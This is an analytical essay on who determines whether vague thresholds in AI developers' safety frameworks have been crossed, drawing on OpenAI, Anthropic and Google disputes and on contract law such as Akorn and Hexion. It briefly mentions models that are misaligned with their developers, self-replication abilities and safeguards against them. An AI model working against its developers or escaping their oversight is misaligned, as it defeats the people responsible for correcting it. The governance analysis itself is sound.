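# Who Decides When a Vague Trigger in an AI Safety Commitment Has Been Met

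## Vague triggers in AI safety commitments and the questions they leave open

In July 2026, several AI safety experts said that models at OpenAI had crossed a line at which the company had promised to halt development. Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) that OpenAI did not say whether the models had crossed it. Nobody outside the company was responsible for deciding.

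AI developers make many promises to act in a stated way if a stated condition is met. The condition is the *trigger*, and its occurrence imposes a duty on someone or releases someone from one. A *determination* is the decision that the trigger has or has not occurred. A determination can be wrong, and a trigger can occur without one, because a model may have a dangerous ability for weeks before anyone tests for it. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That statement expressed doubt. OpenAI announced its determination on September 1, after more tests, in *Path to Astra* (2026), but nobody can date the trigger itself as precisely.

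Most of these promises appear in *safety frameworks*, documents in which a developer describes the levels of model ability that concern it and the safeguards for each. Each level is called a *capability threshold*, and the developer has said it will add safeguards, pause or report when a model reaches it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, before the 2026 rewrites. Thresholds can also be based on other measures, such as computing power, but capability thresholds are the most common, according to the *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible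 Scaling Policy, or RSP.

### Vague words and ambiguous words

A term is *vague* when it has borderline cases, so that people who know all the facts can still disagree about whether it applies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. One is being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Suppose everyone agrees that a model can do this to exactly five such systems. They could still disagree about whether five counts as "many", and the test logs would not settle the question.

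Wording is *ambiguous* when it has two or more distinct readings. An example arose from OpenAI's framework in February 2026, when the company released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. For large-scale use inside the company, the framework's safeguards at that level included protections against a misaligned model (one that works against its developers' intentions). The same table described the risk of such models doing harm "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction. This could mean that every model at the High level needs the protections, or only those that also have long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the narrower reading. Nathan Calvin, general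 counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" in a post quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

Ambiguity and vagueness need different remedies. Someone with authority can remove an ambiguity by picking a reading, and evidence of what the author meant helps them choose. Such evidence helps much less with a vague term, because the author may never have had a boundary in mind. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something one can check. Resolving an ambiguity can also expose a vague term. If OpenAI's reading of its own table is right, the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex becomes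 one about "long-range autonomy", which has no sharp boundary and which OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for.

### Four kinds of trigger

Capability thresholds describe what a model can do. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", which means help beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. Some thresholds include numbers. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeping this up "sustainably for several months". The fraction is exact, but people can still disagree about what counts as a generation and how many months "several" means.

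Other triggers depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also promised there to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that "comes close to building AGI" before OpenAI does. "Comes close" is vague, and so is the definition of AGI it depends on, so nobody can say how close a project is. The wording appears to matter now, judging by the September 2026 Axios headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

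Conditions about rivals depend on facts that a developer may be unable to see. Anthropic has promised to hold itself to a stricter standard, and to delay development as needed, if it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a condition holds and will have to use its best judgment.

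The word "material" appears in commitments about changing a model that has already been assessed. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google commits to assessing a new frontier model before its first release, with an exception for some low-risk releases. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if the model has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could "materially undermine" its reasons for accepting the risk. Google measures the increase from the last version that it fully assessed, so a series of small updates can add up to a material increase. How large an increase must be to count as material remains a matter of judgment.

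The wording of a commitment also affects whose opinion counts. OpenAI defines its Critical level by what a model "can" do, so an outsider with good evidence can argue that OpenAI has the facts wrong. Anthropic wrote that it will consider its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds, and half of Google's test depends on what "we believe". An outsider can argue that the company should have reached that conclusion, but on a literal reading the trigger has not been met until the company reaches it.

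### The questions inside a dispute

A dispute over a trigger usually involves several questions, and the person best placed to answer one may be unable to answer another. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex involved five questions.

1. What do the words mean? Either the High level alone called for the protections or it did so only together with long-range autonomy. A careful reader can work on this without knowing anything about the model.

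2. What are the facts? OpenAI said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, on the strength of proxy tests (tests of something related that is easier to measure) and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that made the complaint, answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

3. Who has the final word? Inside OpenAI a committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it. Anthropic gives the equivalent power to its chief executive and to a designated member of staff, who also interprets the policy. Outside OpenAI there was one candidate. A California law, SB 53, has since January 2026 required major developers to publish a safety framework and keep to it, and the state's Attorney General could have taken up the complaint. The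 office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

4. Who must prove it? OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked it. Both statements can be true. The outcome then depends on the *burden of proof*, the rule that says which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question. OpenAI had used the opposite rule for hacking ability in the very same system card: it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, and treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

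5. What follows if the trigger has occurred? For GPT-5.3-Codex the answer was a set of extra protections and perhaps a fine in the millions of dollars. At the Critical level it is a halt to development, which lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards of a sufficient standard. That verb leaves room to ask whether writing the safeguards down is enough to end the halt, although elsewhere in the framework OpenAI requires working safeguards during development too.

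### Clauses that release a party and thresholds that bind one

Commercial lawyers have argued over vague triggers for far longer than AI developers have, and much of that argument concerns two kinds of clause.

A *material adverse change (MAC) clause*, also called a material adverse effect clause, is common in agreements to buy a company. It lets the buyer withdraw if the company's business seriously worsens between signing and payment, which can be months apart while regulators and shareholders consider the deal. Lenders use similar clauses to refuse to pay out a loan. The parties seldom put a number on "material", but they usually list events that don't count, such as a general recession, so that the buyer bears the risks of the wider economy and the seller bears those of its own business. If the buyer invokes the clause and refuses to pay, the seller can sue, and a judge then has to decide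 whether the decline was bad enough.

A *force majeure clause* excuses a party from performing when a specified outside event prevents it. A steel mill that has promised a customer monthly deliveries might list war, flood, strikes and government orders, followed by a catch-all for other events beyond its control. If a flood shuts the mill, the mill notifies the customer and owes nothing for the deliveries it misses while the flood lasts. But the parties may dispute whether the catch-all covers an epidemic, or whether an event that makes steel ruinously expensive to produce has "prevented" the mill from producing it.

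Clauses of both types release a party from a duty, so the party that invokes one wants the trigger to have occurred. A buyer who regrets the price, for example, has a reason to describe a bad quarter as a collapse. In response, courts tend to read these clauses narrowly and to require the party that invokes one to prove its case.

A developer that admits its model has reached a capability threshold must spend money, delay a product or stop training, so it will usually prefer to conclude that the threshold has not been reached. The law of MAC and force majeure clauses guards against parties claiming too readily that a trigger has been met, but a capability threshold needs a guard against developers being too slow to admit it. Applying the courts' rule unchanged would backfire, because requiring outsiders to prove that a model was "Critical", on a narrow reading of the term, would protect the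 party with a motive to deny it. The reasoning behind the rule still applies, since the side that gains from its own answer should face the most demanding standard.

A buyer's decision is also more visible than a developer's. A buyer has to announce that it is withdrawing, and the seller knows the business well, has money at stake and can go to court. A developer that interprets a threshold in its own favor can keep training without announcing anything, and the people the promise was meant to protect may have no contract with the company and no access to the model.

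The evidence is mixed on how strong the developer's incentive is in practice. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without being sure that it was, and itself decided to rate Astra Critical after delaying parts of that model's development and release. But OpenAI had less to lose by admitting this about Astra by then, because it announced in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. The Midas Project reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when a commitment conflicts with releasing a model, companies seem to put the release first. The Midas Project is a campaign group and a party to one of the disputes it describes.

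Some triggers in AI commitments relax a duty rather than impose one. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It may do so only if it judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, says publicly what it is doing, and stays more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. A developer under commercial pressure would want these conditions to be met, much as a buyer who regrets a deal wants there to be a material adverse change, so the courts' suspicion of the party invoking the clause applies here with little adjustment. Commercial contracts also contain plenty of triggers that impose a duty. An insurer that must pay a claim if it decides a storm was a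 hurricane is in much the same position as a developer deciding whether a model is Critical.

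## The view that the developer should decide

AI developers can argue that they should decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold, because they employ the people who can assess it. Insurers usually make the first decision on a claim for a similar reason. Some of the developers' critics accept part of this argument. The Midas Project grants that there was "a reasonable case" for letting the companies lead, since they understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep up.

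### The argument from superior knowledge

A developer can test a model before any outsider has seen it, and may test a more dangerous version than the one it will sell. OpenAI runs its evaluations on a version that almost never refuses a harmful request, at the highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. An outsider with an ordinary account gets refusals and will tend to underestimate what the model can do. For some triggers, the evidence concerns the company more than the model, and outsiders don't have the company's records. One way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Google may judge its own research thresholds partly by how much its models have sped up its own work.

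But a developer can give others access to its model. After its first warning about Astra, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organizations test the model. OpenAI also concedes that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons, because much of the information is classified, and it looks to US national security officials for help assessing the risk. On that subject, the argument that whoever knows more should decide favors the government.

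The argument also assumes that the developer keeps the staff who have the knowledge. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Some decisions cannot wait for an outsider. OpenAI had a few days of test results when it concluded that Astra might be Critical. It announced this the next day and paused internal work with the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security rules. A court or an agency would have struggled to act overnight. The need for speed supports giving the developer the first decision more than it supports giving it the final one. OpenAI then took more than three weeks to decide that Astra was Critical, and an outside expert who already had access could have reached a view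 in that time.

Developers also argue that nobody can write a good test years ahead. Anthropic tried, but in October 2024 it replaced its predefined tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It also dropped a rule about how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, because it had found that such specifics go out of date. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own had been an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic made it a prompt for more testing instead, because it no longer thought that the ability, at that level, called for those safeguards. A sensible company would want the freedom to make such corrections, but that freedom would also let a company change a threshold because it was inconvenient and give the same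 reasons.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements, says that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. A model that fails an easy hacking exercise almost certainly can't break into a well-defended system, but one that passes might not be able to either. Someone then has to interpret the result, and OpenAI bases its determinations on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

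Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised the White House on AI in 2025, has made a related argument about legislation. As the Midas Project summarizes it, SB 53 is arguably better because it doesn't prescribe what a safety framework must contain. On this view, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The Midas Project agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to the companies writing their own.

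Ball's argument is about who writes a standard, so someone could accept it and still want an outsider to decide whether a developer has met the standard it wrote. The argument supports letting developers decide only if applying a threshold takes the same current technical knowledge as writing it. That is plausible for capability thresholds, where most of the work is choosing and interpreting tests, but it doesn't show that the technologists have to be the developer's own employees.

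Explaining a determination in public can be dangerous. To show that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a developer might have to describe the steps it helps with. Anthropic reserves the right to remove such material from its published Risk Reports, the regular assessments in which it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are. Since July 2026, it has had to show the complete text to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. The danger is a good reason to keep some evidence from the public, but a weaker reason to keep it from an outside judge who has promised secrecy. Anthropic itself plans to show external reviewers a nearly complete text.

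### How the three companies decide

OpenAI follows these steps before it releases a model:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. They compile the results in a Capabilities Report.

2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside specialists.

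3. The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive has designated. That person makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains.

4. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

The group is less independent than this sequence suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board committee may review decisions, but OpenAI does not need its approval. If the chief executive wrongly decides that a model is below Critical, the decision stands unless the board steps in.

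Those rules date from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising them (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company still used the existing Critical threshold when it rated Astra on September 1.

Later that month the company published guidelines for the narrower decision of whether to start or continue a major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Under OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, staff should first write a structured argument about the risks. Another employee then looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, among them the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the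 Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. If they disagree, a single veto stops the run, whereas a disagreement about a capability threshold goes to the chief executive.

Anthropic makes its main decisions through its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Its experts draft a report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. They report the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the board.

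Usually the board and the Trust only receive the decision. They must explicitly approve it when a major part of the case for going ahead is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Extra approval makes sense there, because any company under competitive pressure would be tempted by that argument. But if the chief executive and the officer conclude that a model is below a threshold, nobody else has to approve that conclusion.

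Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves decisions made under it, proposes changes to it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic offsets this unusual combination of jobs by giving staff at least one other executive to complain to, and a board member if the complaint is about the officer. It also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

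Google, whose framework covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, does not name a decision-maker. It releases a model that has reached a threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. It says it also has legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating problems. A member of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google does not explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

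In an update on its responsibility work, Google (2026) partly explains who decides. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, and an AGI Futures Council brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google may mean the forum when it refers to a "governance function". But approving a release is different from finding that a model has reached a threshold, and it is unclear who makes the final decision about thresholds. By contrast, an outsider who suspects a mistake at OpenAI or Anthropic knows whose decision to question.

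Anthropic writes that the best system is probably one in which third parties govern all the leading developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate, and it does not defend its own arrangement as permanent.

### How the law treats a party that judges its own trigger

Contracts often let one side decide whether a trigger has occurred. The leading English-law example for material adverse change (MAC) clauses is *Cukurova Finance International v Alfa Telecom Turkey* (2013), a Privy Council appeal from the British Virgin Islands. Alfa had lent about $1.35 billion against shares in companies that held a stake in Turkcell, a Turkish mobile operator. It could call in the loan if, in its opinion, an event had seriously harmed, or was reasonably likely to harm, the borrower's finances or business. After an arbitration tribunal ruled against the borrower's parent company, Alfa declared a default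 and took the shares.

The judges required only that Alfa hold its opinion honestly and rationally, not that the opinion be correct, and they found that Alfa had met this test. They let the borrower buy the shares back on separate grounds. Alfa declared the default in April 2007 and the ruling came in January 2013, which supports a developer's argument that courts are too slow to decide about an unreleased model.

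The UK Supreme Court was more demanding in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). The chief engineer of a BP tanker disappeared in the Atlantic in 2009. His contract denied his family a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death. An internal inquiry found suicide the most likely explanation, BP adopted that view, and his widow sued.

Lady Hale, in the leading judgment, said that judges should not simply replace the company's opinion with their own, but that a party deciding a question that affects its own liability has a conflict of interest, especially when it is much the stronger party. Such a party must consider what is relevant, ignore what isn't, and avoid a conclusion that no reasonable decision-maker could reach. By three votes to two, the court found that BP had failed to meet this standard because it had not taken into account that suicide is improbable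 enough to require strong evidence. The ruling relied on the special trust between employer and employee, so a court might apply a less demanding standard to a contract between two commercial companies.

When a party's duty under a contract depends on that party being satisfied, American law often begins with an objective test. Under Section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, the preferred test is whether a reasonable person in that party's position would be satisfied, as long as it is practicable to find out. A homeowner who agrees to pay for a boiler "if satisfied" therefore has to pay if it heats the house as a reasonable buyer would expect. There is no such test for taste in portraits, so a sitter who made the same agreement can refuse to pay if they honestly dislike the portrait. The parties can also choose a purely personal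 test if they make that clear.

Some states have claimed that nobody may review their judgment. In 2016 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Central Asia, and Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia relied on a treaty exception that lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in a war or another international emergency. It argued that this wording left a panel of judges with nothing to decide.

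The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. It held that "considers" did not apply to the emergency, and that the panel itself had to decide, as a matter of fact, whether one existed. Russia could largely define its own security interests and choose how to protect them, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be plausibly connected to those interests. Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had amounted to an emergency since 2014 and that the restrictions were not implausible as a response.

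### The minimum, and who could enforce it

Under these authorities, a developer would at least have to hold its opinion honestly, reach it for relevant reasons, and avoid a conclusion that no rational company could reach. A chief executive who privately believed that a model was Critical but announced that it wasn't would fail the first requirement. A company that let a planned release date influence its answer would fail the second, because the date doesn't affect what the model can do. If a model had broken into hundreds of well-defended systems without help, no rational company could deny that it had broken into "many".

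Requiring the developer to be honest and rational helps much less with borderline cases. With five such systems, an honest and careful company could decide either way, and a court applying this standard would accept either answer. A developer that always chose the convenient answer would be hard to catch, because each decision could look reasonable by itself. Self-judgment under this standard protects the public against bad faith and careless procedure, but most of the problem of vagueness remains.

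How much deference a developer could expect would also depend on how its commitment is worded. Anthropic's "if we determine" resembles the clause in Alfa's loan. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't mention anyone's opinion, so a court that treated it as a contract term would probably decide for itself whether a model had met it. The WTO panel's approach suggests that outsiders could check whether a model had reached the threshold, while the developer, which knows its own systems, could choose the safeguards. This division would keep much of what is persuasive in the developers' case.

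All of this law depends on someone having a right to complain. The borrower and the widow had contracts, and Ukraine had a treaty. A developer makes its safety promises to the public, which usually has no contract to sue on, and Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary.

SB 53 fills part of the gap, because California's Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially misleading statement about following it. The law exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances, a standard close to the courts' minimum. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which the Midas Project considers too small to deter companies of this size.

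The law also applies to whichever document the developer has adopted as its framework. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose in May, and describes the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond its legal duties. In the legal document, OpenAI defines the top tier for hacking ability almost exactly as it defines Critical in the Preparedness Framework, but doesn't promise to halt development there. It does promise to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, which would give the Attorney General some reasoning to examine. Anthropic also has a separate legal document, which the Midas Project calls significantly thinner than the RSP, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Google appears not to have split its commitments, as the GovAI member noted with approval in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework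 v3.1*. Its main framework may therefore be easier to enforce than its rivals' main frameworks, even though Google doesn't specify in it who decides.

Employees could notice a dishonest decision sooner than any official. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, and Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop its staff from raising safety concerns in public. Employees can report what they find, but they cannot overturn the decision. A developer could let an outsider challenge it by writing the threshold into a contract with a customer or an insurer, who could then ask a court to decide whether the model had reached it.

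## The view that a court should decide: material adverse change clauses

If a developer wrote a capability threshold into a contract, a judge might have to decide whether the developer's model had reached it. A judge gains nothing from either answer, can make both sides hand over their documents, and has to publish reasons. Later judges build on those reasons, so a phrase that was vague when the parties signed the contract can become a usable test.

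Material adverse change (MAC) clauses show how this happens, because courts have had to decide what "material" means. Most of the leading decisions come from the Delaware Court of Chancery, a business court that sits without a jury. The judge decides whether the change has occurred, because MAC clauses, unlike the clause in Alfa's loan, don't depend on one party's opinion.

### A bad quarter is not enough

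On January 1, 2001, Tyson Foods, the leading chicken distributor in the United States, agreed to buy IBP, the leading beef distributor, for $30 a share. Tyson had raised its bid by $4 a share even after learning of an accounting fraud at an IBP subsidiary and a coming slump in the beef business. Then a severe winter hurt both companies. By March Tyson's founder no longer wanted the deal, and Tyson's lawyers looked for grounds to end it. In court they argued that IBP had suffered a material adverse effect, a reason Tyson had not given publicly when it withdrew.

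In *In re IBP, Inc. Shareholders Litigation* (2001), Tyson's contract to buy IBP gave almost no guidance on how bad an effect had to be to count as material. One poor quarter might be very important to a speculator, but Tyson was buying IBP to keep. The judge, Leo Strine, therefore took the view of a "reasonable acquiror" and asked whether something had damaged IBP's earning power over a period "measured in years rather than months".

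Excluding a one-off accounting gain, IBP's operating earnings in the first quarter of 2001 were 64% lower than a year earlier. Strine accepted that a whole year at that rate would have been material. But IBP had earned an average of $1.85 a share from 1996 to 1998, and analysts expected it to earn between $1.50 and $1.74 in 2001 and at least $2.33 in 2002. Tyson's own investment bank still thought $30 a share was a fair price. Strine ordered Tyson to complete the purchase.

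Strine was "confessedly torn". He had already decided that a buyer must make "a strong showing", because merger contracts deal with many specific risks at length and the general clause is only a backstop for unknown ones. Tyson had not made that showing. The new definition narrowed the dispute but left a borderline case, and he needed the burden of proof to settle it.

### The buyer has to prove its case

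Hexion, a chemical company owned by the private equity firm Apollo, agreed in July 2007 to buy its competitor Huntsman. Within a year, Huntsman's results had worsened and credit had become scarce. Hexion sued to get out of the deal, and the court held a six-day trial in September 2008, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's case summary, *Hexion Specialty Chemicals, Inc. v. Huntsman Corp*. The judge, Stephen Lamb, ruled later that month.

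Huntsman's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA, a common measure of how much a business makes from its operations) had fallen by 19.9% between the first half of 2007 and the first half of 2008. Its forecast for the whole of 2008 was 32% lower than the one it had made a year earlier. Lamb gave the missed forecasts no weight, because Hexion had agreed in the contract that Huntsman made no promises about them. He also refused to start with Hexion's evidence that Huntsman had done worse than most other chemical companies. That comparison was relevant to the clause's exception for industry-wide troubles, which a court doesn't need to consider until it has found a serious enough decline, and Lamb did not find one.

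The parties also disagreed about who had to prove whether a material adverse effect had occurred. Hexion relied on a general rule that someone who sues on a contract must show that its conditions were met, and one condition here was that Huntsman had suffered no such effect. Lamb replied that most conditions concern plain facts, such as whether someone performed an act, and that material adverse effect clauses are different. Lamb held that, unless the contract clearly says otherwise, the party that wants to escape its promise must prove that the effect occurred. Lamb called this a heavy burden and noted that no buyer had yet met it in a Delaware merger case.

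The trial also uncovered facts that Huntsman could hardly have discovered by itself. Apollo had kept the firm that was assessing the merged company's solvency from speaking to Huntsman's managers. Hexion's lawyers had suggested that a pensions expert remove a warning that his information was limited. Lamb found that the lawsuit had influenced both sides' forecasts, with Apollo's looking too low and Huntsman's somewhat too high. An AI developer and its critics would probably produce test results that differ in the same way, and a court can question both parties under oath.

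### The first buyer to succeed

Over the next ten years, many deal lawyers came to believe that the courts would never find a material adverse effect, according to *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius* (Slack and Glasser, 2018). The Court of Chancery found one on October 1, 2018, in a 246-page opinion (Bookout and Micheletti, 2018, *Analyzing Akorn*).

Fresenius, a German healthcare group, agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. Akorn's business collapsed in the next quarter. That autumn an anonymous whistleblower wrote to Fresenius that Akorn was breaking the rules on developing and testing drugs. Fresenius used its contractual right to inspect the company and found that much of Akorn's data could not be trusted. Fresenius ended the agreement in April 2018, and Akorn sued to make it complete the purchase.

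In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, Laster (2018) ruled for Fresenius on three grounds. Akorn's business had suffered a material adverse effect. Its assurances about regulatory compliance were false enough that one could reasonably expect such an effect. Akorn had also failed to run its business in the ordinary way while the sale was pending.

On the first ground, Akorn's revenue in the second quarter of 2017 was 29% lower than a year earlier, and its operating income was 84% lower. Its full-year EBITDA fell by 55% in 2017, and the decline had lasted a full year with no sign of ending. Akorn blamed new competition, and the contract had an exception for industry-wide problems. But the exception did not protect Akorn, because it had suffered significantly more from the new competition than its competitors had, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018)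 noted.

On the second ground, Laster estimated that the regulatory problems would cost about $900 million in repairs and delays, or 21% of the $4.3 billion that the deal valued Akorn's shares at. He found that this was material in the circumstances but warned lawyers not to treat any percentage as a fixed cutoff.

Laster also contrasted Fresenius with the buyers in earlier cases, who had regretted a purchase because of industry-wide trouble and did not seem to believe their own claims. Fresenius had asked Akorn to explain the decline, received unconvincing answers, and kept working to complete the deal while it investigated. Akorn's lawyers argued that Fresenius had buyer's remorse. Laster agreed that there was some evidence of this, but decided that events at Akorn justified any second thoughts. His decision shows that a party can be right that a trigger has been met even if it wanted that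 outcome.

Fresenius only had to prove the facts behind its withdrawal by the ordinary standard of proof, a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely true than not. The burden is heavy because of how much a buyer must show. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling on December 7, two days after the case was submitted to it (*Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, 2018).

### Two buyers after Akorn

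Withdrawing from a deal remained hard after *Akorn*. In *Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific* (2019), the buyer had agreed to pay up to $275 million for a small company whose only product was a device for treating heavy menstrual bleeding. Channel then discovered that its head of quality had been stealing from it and had falsified documents, some of which had gone to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The problem resembled Akorn's trouble with data, but Channel worked out a plan with the FDA to repeat the affected work, and the FDA approved the device before the contract's deadline. The court found that Boston Scientific had not shown that a material adverse effect had occurred or was reasonably to be expected, and ordered it to buy the company.

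In *AB Stable VIII v. MAPS Hotels* (2020), a South Korean buyer had agreed to pay $5.8 billion for fifteen American luxury hotels, and the pandemic emptied them before the sale was complete. Laster, again the judge, assumed that the damage was bad enough to trigger the material adverse change clause. But he held that the clause's exception for "natural disasters or calamities" covered a pandemic, although the contract didn't mention pandemics, so the buyer had to bear that risk. He still let the buyer out of the deal because the seller had broken a more specific promise that was easier to check. It had promised to keep running the hotels as it had in the past, but it closed some of them and cut back sharply at the rest.

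### The test in order

A court that follows these decisions works through four steps.

1. How large is the change? The court compares the business with its own earlier results, usually quarter against the same quarter, and looks at the company as a whole. Trouble in one small division is rarely enough.

2. How long will it last? The decline has to threaten earnings for years. Evidence about its cause matters here, because a hard winter ends and a new competitor may not.

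3. Did the contract give this risk to the buyer? An exception for recessions or disasters does so, often with a proviso that returns the risk to the seller if the event hurts its company much more than others in the industry. In IBP's contract there were no such exceptions, and Strine told IBP that it should have bargained for one.

4. Who has to prove it? The buyer must prove that the change was large and lasting. The seller must then prove that an exception applies, and the buyer must prove any disproportionate harm that would defeat the exception.

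The test is also used in England, at least in private sales. (A panel, not a judge, decides such questions in takeovers of British listed companies.) In *BM Brazil v. Sibanye* (2024), a South African mining company had agreed to pay $1.2 billion for two Brazilian mines, but withdrew after part of one pit's wall collapsed. The High Court considered the Delaware decisions and ruled that the collapse was not material. The judge, more willing than Laster to suggest numbers, said that a loss of a fifth of the equity value would probably count and a loss of a tenth would not.

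He also held that only the event and its consequences mattered, so the buyer could not rely on existing weaknesses in the mine that the collapse might have revealed. This distinction between a change and a discovery is important for AI because a new test often reveals an ability the model already had.

### The test applied to Gemini 3 Deep Think

On February 12, 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models put extra effort into hard problems. Under the safety framework then in force, Google promised a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, Google called the release "a major upgrade" and reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google had assessed in November 2025, had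 scored 31.1%.

When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google DeepMind's earlier *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives this some support, because it describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model. When asked again, Google said it had run additional safety evaluations, and that they had confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the company still held that the framework had not required them. The results Google published for the new version, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and physics, but not safety.

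A week after the release, Google launched a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reported that a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode", found that the model had not reached any of Google's critical levels. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, now describes the mode as built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project and Mowshowitz both infer that the February 12 version already ran on the new model. If they are right, Google's first answer was wrong about which model people were using.

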